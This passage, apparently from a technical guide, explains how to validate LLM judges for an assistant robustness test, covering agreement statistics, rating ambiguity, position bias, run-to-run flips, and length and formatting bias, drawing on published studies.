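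Testers should report sensitivity and specificity alongside whichever summary they prefer, because a shop that worries about customers turning up without a receipt cares more about sensitivity. The sample also needs enough failures to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a judge finds 4 failures out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 12% to 74%. If it finds 40 out of 100, the interval runs from about 30% to 50%. At a failure rate of 5%, collecting 100 natural failures means labelling about 2,000 pairs. Testers can reduce the labelling by creating failures, deleting the receipt condition from good answers, but a judge may find these easier to spot than natural failures.

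### The MT-Bench study of 2023

Much of the early confidence in judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 open-ended questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Every question had a follow-up, such as a request to rewrite a travel blog post so that each sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

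The study defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first question of each conversation, the results were:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues concluded that strong judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time, "the same level of agreement between humans".

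The 80% figure is weak evidence about robustness verdicts because it leaves out every comparison in which either side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. That excludes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and people, more than a third. Most pairs in a robustness test should be ties or nearly so, which makes the lower row more relevant. In that row, two people agreed 67% of the time on the follow-up questions and GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time, so GPT-4's small lead over people disappears. When GPT-4 scored each answer separately, it agreed with people 60% of the time on the first questions, with ties included.

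Agreement also depended on how much the two models differed in strength. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of the comparisons without ties when the models were similar, and on nearly 100% when one was much stronger. In a robustness test, both answers come from the same system, so judging them is more like the harder task of comparing models of similar strength.

When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Testers should collect human labels before raters see any verdict from the judge, because otherwise part of the agreement may come from persuasion.

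### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) says that MT-Bench had become the most widely used benchmark for judges by 2026. The researchers ran 21 judges from nine companies on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert votes. JudgeBench has 350 items in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible, so the models might do better with it.

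Selected results show that the usual percentage gives little information about how closely judges agree with human raters. Exact match here means raw agreement on items where the human vote was not a tie.

| Judge | MT-Bench, exact match | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
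| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below exact match for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues call this gap kappa deflation and attribute it to chance agreement, which raw percentages include. They recommend treating kappa, which corrects for chance, as the main result.

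Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, though. With three equally common verdicts, it is one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.78, but the study reports values near 0.48. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which exact match leaves out but kappa appears to include. The 2023 figures fit this explanation because 66% agreement with ties gives a kappa of about 0.49 by the same formula. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points, roughly what chance agreement of one half would produce.

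The low kappas on MT-Bench seem to come mainly from judges and people disagreeing about which answers are equally good. This disagreement matters little for most uses of a judge, but a robustness test depends on deciding whether two answers are equally good.

The judges' ranking also changed from benchmark to benchmark. Norman and colleagues report in their abstract that the largest shift was 14 places, but by the kappas in their results it was 15, with Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. More than half of the judges moved by at least four places.

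Some of this movement is noise. All 21 judges lie within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, with an average gap of less than one point between neighbours, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench the same judges spread over 60 points, from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also test different abilities, since MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the answer people prefer and JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct one. Whether an answer states the conditions of a return is a question of correctness, so the shop should give little weight to a judge's place on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues advise testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one for preference and one for correctness. Labelled pairs from the shop's own assistant would be better still.

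### Comparisons with expert graders

Agreement with graduate students voting on chatbot answers is a fairly weak test, so Dev and colleagues compared judges with specialists. Their RAND study used four sets of graded texts, including 235 school essays, each marked by two or three trained graders, and 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each marked by three biologists with doctorates. They averaged or otherwise combined the experts' marks and measured how far each judge's score was from the result.

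Giving the judge the whole rubric in a single prompt worked best, with an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline judges'. Having the judge score a rubric split into weighted subcriteria consistently did worse.

Dev and colleagues also had people without expert training grade with the same rubrics as the judge. Three administrative assistants marked 47 of the essays, and three research assistants marked the biology answers. The best judge's grades were about as close to the experts' grades as these people's were, and closer in some cases. The researchers describe this human comparison as a small, preliminary pilot. The judges were older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

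For the shop, this suggests that a judge could replace a temporary worker using a rubric, but not necessarily the manager who wrote the returns policy. An average error also doesn't show how many pass-or-fail verdicts are wrong. On a scale from 1 to 6 where 4 or higher passes, if the expert gives 4, a judge that gives 3 is off by one point and raises a false alarm, while a judge that gives 6 is off by two points but reaches the correct verdict.

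Agreement can also vary greatly between requirements. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa against a human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

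The majority vote's kappa varied by criterion, however, from 0.34 for whether the reply embellished what the user had said to 0.97 for whether it failed to refer the user to help. Checking for a referral probably requires little interpretation, since a reply either contains one or doesn't. The shop's judge might likewise be excellent at checking the 30-day limit and poor at recognising an indirect reference to the receipt. A single kappa for the whole rubric would hide this difference, so the tester should calculate agreement for each point separately.

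### Agreement between people as a yardstick

When people disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them, so a judge's agreement with people is meaningful only when compared with how often people agree with each other. Agreement between people is not an upper limit for a judge. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, compared with 81% between people, is therefore possible and doesn't show that its judgment is superhuman.

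A simple model shows where the ceiling really is. Suppose that every comparison has one right verdict, that each person gives it with the same probability *p*, and that people make their mistakes independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

For this to equal 81%, *p* must be about 0.89. A judge that was always right would then agree with a randomly chosen person 89% of the time, so the ceiling is above the human figure but below 100%.

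By the same calculation, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time is right about 94% of the time, more often than any one person. This is the most favourable reading of the MT-Bench result, and it assumes that mistakes are independent. If GPT-4 and the students both overrated answers with a confident tone, for example, they would agree more often without being right more often.

Under the same model, a majority of three such people would be right about 97% of the time, so comparing the judge with a majority rather than with one person removes much of the human error from the result. A tester who can collect only one label per pair should at least have a second person label part of the sample, and report the agreement between the two people next to the judge's agreement with the human labels.

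All of this assumes that there is one right verdict and that disagreement means somebody made a mistake, which may not be true for an answer such as C ("Yes, within 30 days").

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

If the shop asks its staff whether C is an acceptable answer to the lamp question, and the instructions don't mention receipts, careful people will disagree about whether to pass or fail it. Many will think either verdict is defensible, but the form only lets them choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how such cases affect the validation of judges.

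They distinguish two ways to collect ratings. With forced choice, each rater has to pick one option. With a response set, each rater marks every option they consider reasonable, so a rater can mark "pass", "fail" or both. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how the second kind of rating turns into the first:

**o** = **F** **E** **θ**

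The list **θ** contains the shares of raters who, on careful reflection, would mark only "pass", only "fail" or both. The matrix **E** adds errors from lapses of attention. The matrix **F** describes which option people pick when they find both reasonable but may choose only one. The tester sees **o**, the shares of "pass" and "fail" on the forms.

Different opinions can produce the same **o**. If ten raters split five to five over an answer, five may firmly accept it and five firmly reject it, or all ten may find both verdicts reasonable and pick one at random. Only half of the raters would accept the answer in the first case, but all of them would in the second. The usual next step, reducing the ratings to one majority label per item, also erases the size of the split.

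This can lead a tester to choose the wrong judge. For example, suppose ten staff members rate C, and those who find both verdicts reasonable pick "fail" to be safe. Two judges each rate C ten times under both methods, with some randomness between runs.

| | Only "pass" reasonable | Only "fail" reasonable | Both reasonable | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 pass, 8 fail |
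| Judge 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 pass, 2 fail |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 pass, 8 fail |

Judge 1 interprets the requirement exactly as the staff do, and differs only in choosing "pass" when both verdicts are reasonable. Judge 2 interprets the requirement much more strictly. But on the forced-choice forms, Judge 2 matches the staff perfectly and Judge 1 scores poorly, so anyone using the usual validation would select Judge 2.

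Suppose the shop then counts an answer as a failure only if fewer than half of its staff would accept it. Eight of the ten staff members consider "pass" reasonable, so C should pass. Judge 1 also rates "pass" as reasonable in eight runs out of ten and gives the correct result. Judge 2 does so in only two runs and reports a false alarm. Both judges will give the same results for every answer that leaves out the receipt in the same way.

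Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing the response sets directly. For each option, the tester calculates the share of raters who marked it and the share of the judge's runs that did, squares the difference, and adds up the results. For C, the total is 0 for Judge 1 and (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 for Judge 2, whose total comes entirely from the "pass" option.

The published version tests the idea with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, though in some tasks both methods selected the same judge. The researchers measured how well the selected judges did their jobs afterwards, such as making the same accept-or-reject decisions as people or estimating how often a property occurs.

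The earlier version shows that the gap arises because models forced to choose resolve unclear cases very differently from each other. When judges rating the fluency of summaries picked the negative option, they would also have accepted the positive one in 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on one common agreement measure for this task, but its estimate of how many summaries were fluent had an error 28 percentage points larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

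This evidence is weakened by the datasets containing only forced-choice ratings from people, so the researchers could not observe which other options people would have accepted. They assumed a range of values based on how the models behaved and calculated the results for each. The advantage of response sets was small when people rarely found both options reasonable, and grew as this became more common. The size of the problem in a real test therefore depends on how ambiguous its instructions are, which the tester can measure. In the experiments, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for 100 items was enough to select judges almost as well as with complete information.

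The easier remedy is to remove the ambiguity. Guerdan and colleagues recommend doing this wherever possible, by telling raters how to resolve unclear cases or by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Once the shop's instructions specify whether an answer has to mention the receipt, any remaining disagreement about C is due to a mistake.

If the shop hasn't decided whether to accept answers that omit the receipt, a better judge won't settle the result of the test. Suppose 500 answer pairs contain 15 clear failures and another 20 in which the reply to the misspelt question omits the receipt, like C. The failure rate is 3% if the shop accepts those 20 and 7% if it doesn't. With a threshold of 5%, the assistant passes in the first case and fails in the second, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

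## Position bias and verdicts that change between runs

Even with clear instructions, a judge may pass an answer pair in one run and fail it in another, given exactly the same prompt. It may also change its verdict when the tester swaps the order of the two answers. Most changes between identical runs come from randomness in how the model writes its reply, and a majority vote over several runs reduces them. A change after a swap often comes from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. Rerunning the prompt in the same order doesn't reduce this bias.

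### Measuring the two faults

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures instability between runs with the flip rate. The tester runs one comparison *N* times, counts the wins for each answer and the ties, and calculates

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / *N*.

If 50 runs give 43 wins for answer A, 5 for answer B and 2 ties, the flip rate is 14%. This is the chance that a single run differs from the most common verdict. Two runs differ from each other more often, here about 25% of the time.

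To measure position bias, the tester gives the judge each pair in both orders and calculates the conflict rate, the share of pairs that get conflicting verdicts. This rate is the pair instability that Feng and colleagues measured with Sage.

A high conflict rate can come from random verdicts as well as position bias, because a judge that picks at random contradicts itself in half of all pairs. The tester therefore needs to rerun some pairs in the same order as a control, and to count, among the conflicts, how often the judge picked the first position both times and how often the second. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists separate measures for these checks: repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness.

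A judge that always picks the second answer never changes its verdict when the same prompt is repeated (a flip rate of 0%), but always changes it when the answers are swapped (a conflict rate of 100%). Real judges can come close to this. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open models on 100 pairs from JudgeBench, set to always select the most probable next piece of text. Repeating a prompt changed no verdicts. Swapping the answers changed 19 verdicts for Qwen3-4B, 30 for Qwen3-8B, 43 for Llama 3.1 8B and 47 for Qwen3-1.7B. Norman and colleagues likewise found that the judge with the most repeatable verdicts was among the most position-biased.

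### How often identical comparisons give different verdicts

Yagubyan used 29 tasks from ten categories, including writing, coding and maths. Each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at the default level of randomness, for a total of 2,900 comparisons. The average flip rate was 13.6%.

The flips were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on a reasoning task, where its most common verdict came up in 22 of the 50 runs. A rate above 50% is possible because there are three verdicts.

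The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so the 13.6% may reflect position bias as well as inconsistency between runs. Setting the sampling temperature to zero cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. An order effect would probably have remained at that setting, so most of the flips seem to come from random sampling. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider's servers run the model, but the changing order could also explain some of them.

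Yagubyan's figure for position bias is hard to interpret. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first in 72% of tasks, but uses "A" for both the answer shown first and the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. These can't always be the same answer when the order is random. Yagubyan concedes that a preference for the model's own answers may explain part of the result.

A verdict can also depend on the prompt's wording, which rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal. When Yagubyan rephrased the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A tester who edits the judge's prompt between tests of two versions of the shop's assistant may therefore mistake the effect of the edit for a change in the assistant.

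### How strongly judges favour a position

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) give much cleaner figures for position bias in *BayesJudge*. They had three judges each compare the same 1,000 pairs of machine-written summaries of news articles in both orders, with ties allowed and the randomness set to zero. The table shows how many pairs got conflicting verdicts. "Other conflicts" are cases such as a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

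| Judge | All conflicts | Second position both times | First position both times | Other conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in 79% of pairs. The prompt asked for a single letter and no explanation, so the bias might differ with another prompt or task. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also did badly in *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 judges on answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. It was among the five judges with the most conflicts.

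A tester can't assume which position a judge will favour. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that most judges favoured the first position, whereas all three judges in the table favour the second. Even judges from one company can differ. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

### Why close answers are the worst case

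The model behind BayesJudge shows how position and quality combine. Each answer pair has a number *θ*, which is positive if the judge considers A better and negative if it considers B better, and a number *τ*, which is higher if a tie is more likely. Each judge has a position bias *β*, which is positive if it favours the first answer. When A comes first, the probabilities of the three verdicts are proportional to

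- e^(*θ* + *β*) for A,
- e^*τ* for a tie,
- e^(−*θ* − *β*) for B.

When B comes first, *β* changes sign and everything else stays the same.

Suppose that ties are not allowed and that the judge always returns its more probable verdict. It picks A in one order if *θ* + *β* is positive, and in the other if *θ* − *β* is positive, where *θ* is the perceived difference in quality and *β* is the position bias. If *θ* is smaller than *β*, ignoring the signs, the position decides the verdict and the two verdicts conflict.

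Zhang and colleagues estimated *β* at about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two answers are equally good and *τ* = 0, the formula gives the second answer a 37% chance of winning with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 53% with GPT-4o-mini and 91% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that position bias varies with the gap in quality between the answers. In Sage, conflicts were more common when one model had written all the answers. In a separate check on 1,120 answer pairs, Feng and colleagues found that conflict rates varied by judge, with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

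Most pairs in a robustness test are close in this way, so a conflict rate from a benchmark that compares strong models with weak ones will probably be too low.

### How judging both orders can hide failures

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. If the same answer wins twice, it wins the comparison, and if the verdicts conflict, the tester records a tie. This works well for ranking systems against each other, because a tie gives neither system an advantage and the judge's preference for a position cancels out.

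But in a robustness test, a tie means that the two answers are equally acceptable, so the pair passes. Every conflict that position bias causes then counts as evidence that the assistant is robust. Take the extreme case of a judge that always picks the second answer, and a shop that fails a pair if the judge prefers the answer to the clean question:

| How the shop orders the answers | What the judge reports |
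|---|---|
| Clean answer always first | Every pair passes |
| Clean answer always second | Every pair fails |
| Random order | About half of the pairs fail |
| Both orders, conflicts count as ties | Every pair passes |

The judge provides no information about the answers in any of these rows. A failure rate of 100% or 50% would probably make the shop suspicious, but a rate of 0% after checking both orders looks like an excellent result.

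Less extreme bias can also change the result. Suppose 40 of the shop's 500 answer pairs (8%) are real failures and the threshold is 5%. The judge detects the problem in all 40 and raises no false alarms, but in 20 of them its position bias outweighs the difference between the answers, so the verdicts conflict. The shop records those 20 as ties and reports a failure rate of 4%, so the assistant passes. The rule prevents false alarms on good pairs but also causes missed failures.

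This is a deduction from the rule, since neither BayesJudge nor *Will the Judge Flip?* includes a robustness test. But their counts show how many ties the rule would produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 of 1,000 pairs, so at most 92 pairs could have a winner, however bad some of the summaries were. Human raters' scores for the same summaries were exactly tied in only 15% of cases. The raters may have seen more pairs as roughly equal, but it is very unlikely that they saw 91% that way.

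The results on JudgeBench are more worrying, because one answer in each pair is correct and the other is wrong. Shaik and colleagues had four judges compare 534 such pairs in both orders. The best judge gave conflicting verdicts on 168 pairs and the worst on 269. Recording these conflicts as ties would treat a right and a wrong answer as equal in 31% to 50% of cases. If a typo had caused the wrong answer, the robustness test would miss it. All four judges were small, so a strong judge should do better.

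A simple improvement is to record pairs with conflicting verdicts as unresolved, separately from pairs judged a tie in both orders. Suppose the judge prefers the clean answer in both orders for 20 of 500 pairs and gives conflicting verdicts for 50. If its consistent verdicts are right, the failure rate is between 4% and 14%. With a threshold of 5%, the shop can't declare a pass or a fail until its staff have read the 50 unresolved pairs.

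Choosing one of the two conflicting verdicts wouldn't reliably give the right answer for these pairs. In Shaik and colleagues' data, the verdict from the original order was right in 60–69% of the pairs without a conflict, but in only 47–51% of the pairs with one, which is no better than chance.

### Alternatives to recording a tie

Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of answer order, but the scores still vary between runs. Yagubyan had both judges score each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, and random variation accounted for 45% of the variance. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, while the two answers to a task differed by an average of only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Comparing two single scores is therefore almost useless when the answers are close, and checking each answer against a cut-off is safer.

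Whether a judge is more accurate when it scores answers separately or when it chooses between them may depend on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how often judges identified the better answer in RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B was right in 79% of cases with separate scores and in 74% when it chose between two answers. GPT-4o did slightly better when it chose, at 90.5% against 88%. These results concern preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about pass-or-fail verdicts.

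A majority vote over several runs reduces random variation. If every run had the same 13.6% chance of differing from the usual verdict, a majority of three would give the usual verdict 95% of the time. Yagubyan found that reaching 95% took 11 runs, because the flips are concentrated in difficult tasks. On the 15 tasks with flip rates of at least 10%, even 50 runs did not reach 95%.

A tester can save money by running every pair three times and adding runs only where the verdicts differ. The tester should split the runs evenly between the two orders, because 11 runs in one order would all have the same position bias.

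**Verdict probabilities.** The probabilities a judge assigns to each verdict show how close its decision was. Suppose a judge gives A 90% and B 8% when A comes first, but A 40% and B 55% when B comes first. The two written verdicts conflict, so the usual rule is to record a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 65% and B 31.5%, so A wins.

Wang and colleagues found that averaging before choosing a verdict, rather than after, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, with ties counting as half right. The two methods give the same result when the verdicts agree, so the whole gain came from pairs with conflicting verdicts. This is good evidence that two responses often differ in quality even when the verdicts on them conflict.

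For a robustness test, however, this method has the opposite weakness of nearly always picking a winner, even when both answers are fine. The tester therefore has to set a minimum gap in probability before counting a failure, and should choose that gap using pairs that people have labelled. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that these probabilities shift towards one option when the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, although explaining first made Llama 3.1 8B more accurate at choosing between two answers.

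With an open model, a tester may be able to predict conflicts from a single run. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before the verdict. Given one pair with a conflict and one without, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the conflicting pair 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. That could help a tester decide which pairs to run again in the other order, but it is too unreliable to replace the second run altogether.

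Another option is to estimate the position bias with a statistical model and subtract it. In BayesJudge, the logarithm of the odds of A against B is 2*θ* + 2*β* when A comes first and 2*θ* − 2*β* when B comes first, where *θ* represents A's advantage over B and *β* the advantage of coming first. Adding the two cancels the bias and leaves 4*θ*, and subtracting the second from the first leaves 4*β*. With only one order, a tester can't separate the two effects. In practice the judge returns only a verdict, not its odds, so the statistical model has to combine many pairs to estimate *β*.

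DIAL uses a similar formula to rank whole systems. The log-odds that judge *k* prefers system *i* to system *j* are

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b*ₖ

when *i* comes first, and *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b*ₖ when it comes second. Here *s* is the quality that the judge attributes to each system and *b* is the judge's position bias. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from their 21 judges and fitted the formula to the roughly 381,000 that were not ties. The bias varied considerably in both size and direction.

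A harder test of DIAL used only the five judges with the most conflicts, discarded 95% of the comparisons in one of the two answer orders, and added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time. DIAL's predictions of human preferences remained stable, while those of a method that ignored the order of the answers became much worse.

The shop could treat its assistant's answers to clean and misspelt questions as if they came from two systems, and use DIAL to estimate how much typos lower the quality. It would not learn how many pairs fail, because DIAL compares average quality and leaves out ties, which are the most common correct verdict in a robustness test.

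BayesJudge is closer to what the shop needs, since it gives each pair a probability of being a tie. It also needs human labels from people who are free to call a tie. When Zhang and colleagues used it to predict the verdicts of an expert whose labels they had held back, it was right 65% of the time. That was the best result of any method they tested on the experts, but it is too low to settle the shop's unresolved pairs without a person reading them.

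## Sensitivity to length, layout, tone and language

The shop's assistant can write "Yes, within 30 days with the receipt" as plain text or as a bulleted list without changing its meaning, but a judge may still favour one version. Swapping the order of the answers does not reveal this preference, because each answer keeps its layout.

A judge's preference for certain styles matters in a robustness test because changing the question can also change the style of the answer. A customer who types "can i retrun a lmap" may get a shorter or chattier reply than one who types the question without errors, or a reply that opens with an apology for not fully understanding. If typos shift the style the same way throughout the test, the judge's preference shifts the failure rate in one direction.

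Suppose 10 of the shop's 500 answer pairs are real failures, and in 50 of the acceptable pairs the typo made the assistant drop its bullet points. The shop counts a pair as a failure if the judge prefers the clean answer in both orders. If the judge does so for all 10 real failures and for 30 of those 50 acceptable pairs, the reported failure rate is 8%, while the true rate is 2%. The shop can't detect the 30 false failures by looking for conflicting verdicts, because the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

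In the BayesJudge formula, averaging the two orders cancels the position bias *β*. But a preference for the clean answer's style is the same in both orders, so it adds to *θ*, the perceived difference in quality, and remains in the average.

### Length

Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour the longer of two equally good answers. To test for it in 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. All three had correctly called a tie between identical answers, so passing that check does not rule out verbosity bias.

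*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much answer length affected AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard that used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. Prompting it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

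Their remedy was to fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer is

*p* = logistic(*m* + *c* × tanh(*d*/*s*) + *i*).

Here *m* stands for the quality of the tested model relative to the baseline, *i* for the difficulty of the instruction, *d* for the difference in length and *s* for the typical size of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less once an answer is much longer. Setting *d* to zero estimates what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. After this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the leaderboard's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

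This correction may remove real failures from the shop's results. "Yes, within 30 days" is shorter than the full answer because it leaves out the receipt. If typos often cause such omissions, the statistical model may attribute the judge's preference for the full answer to length. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term to reduce this risk, but their method still estimates an average win rate, not a verdict on any single pair.

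More reassuringly, Norman and colleagues found in 2026 that the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested. The result covers only English answers from MT-Bench, one pairwise comparison prompt, and judges with step-by-step reasoning turned off or limited. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that verbosity bias is solved for other tasks and rubrics.

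The result also doesn't show how judges behave when two answers are equally good. MT-Bench answers come from models of different strength, so a difference in quality often decides the verdict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts, so the expected verdict was a tie. The table shows how often each judge preferred the longer answer minus how often it preferred the shorter one. It also shows the corresponding difference for pairs that varied only in layout.

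| Judge | Longer minus shorter | Formatted minus plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five models were also among Norman and colleagues' judges, and none had a correlation above 0.004 in that study. A near-zero correlation on ordinary answers therefore doesn't rule out a strong preference between equivalent answers, and most pairs in a robustness test should be equivalent. The direction of the preference also varies between judges, so a tester can't apply one correction to all of them.

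Soumik also tested whether the judges preferred longer answers when the extra text was useful. In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. The judges chose the complete answer in 88–100% of cases, but three of the five also rewarded filler.

Filler is not always clearly harmless, however. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three people whether various edits made a scientific claim go further than its evidence. The annotators agreed on at least 97% of labels for changes of layout, tone or word order, but on only 40% for sentences with added explanatory detail. The researchers dropped both kinds of length edit from the study. Some of the padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. The shop could have the same problem if the assistant explains that a receipt is "the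 printed slip from the till", because a customer with an emailed receipt may conclude that the shop won't accept it.

People can also exploit a judge's weaknesses to mislead it deliberately.

### Layout

The last column of the table concerns Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. Each pair had the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and four of the five judges strongly preferred the Markdown version.

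The preference for bullet points would be reasonable if readers find them easier to follow, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges 73–97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what readers in general prefer, but the gap between them and those four judges is large.

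Having the judge analyse the answers step by step before giving its verdict reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, or telling the judge to ignore them. The shop can safely strip the formatting unless its requirements cover layout, such as a requirement that the assistant present the steps of a return as a list.

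### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a tool from the research organisation RAND that tests a judge much as a robustness test examines an assistant. It takes answers with known scores, edits them, and checks whether the judge gives each edited answer the score it should have. Some edits preserve the meaning and should leave the score alone:

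- Layout edits add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces within lines, or indent lines, without changing any words.
- Paraphrases change the wording and sentence structure.
- Length edits expand or compress the answer while keeping its facts.

Another edit makes the answer clearly break the rubric or deserve the opposite label, so the verdict should flip. The tool also resubmits some answers without edits to show how the judge performs without them.

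The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, and HarmBench covers harmful content. Both mainly required yes-or-no verdicts. PERSUADE consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6. Language models wrote the edits and helped to check them. The table shows how often the judges' scores matched the expected ones, averaged over the four judges and, for layout, over the three kinds of edit.

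| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, repeated | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter | 73% | not reported | 48% |
| Meaning reversed | 50% | 63% | not run |

Layout edits gave worse results than paraphrases on HarmBench and PERSUADE, but better results on FORTRESS. Dev, Sloan and colleagues infer that typos probably disrupt judges more than changes of meaning do, but none of their tests included typos.

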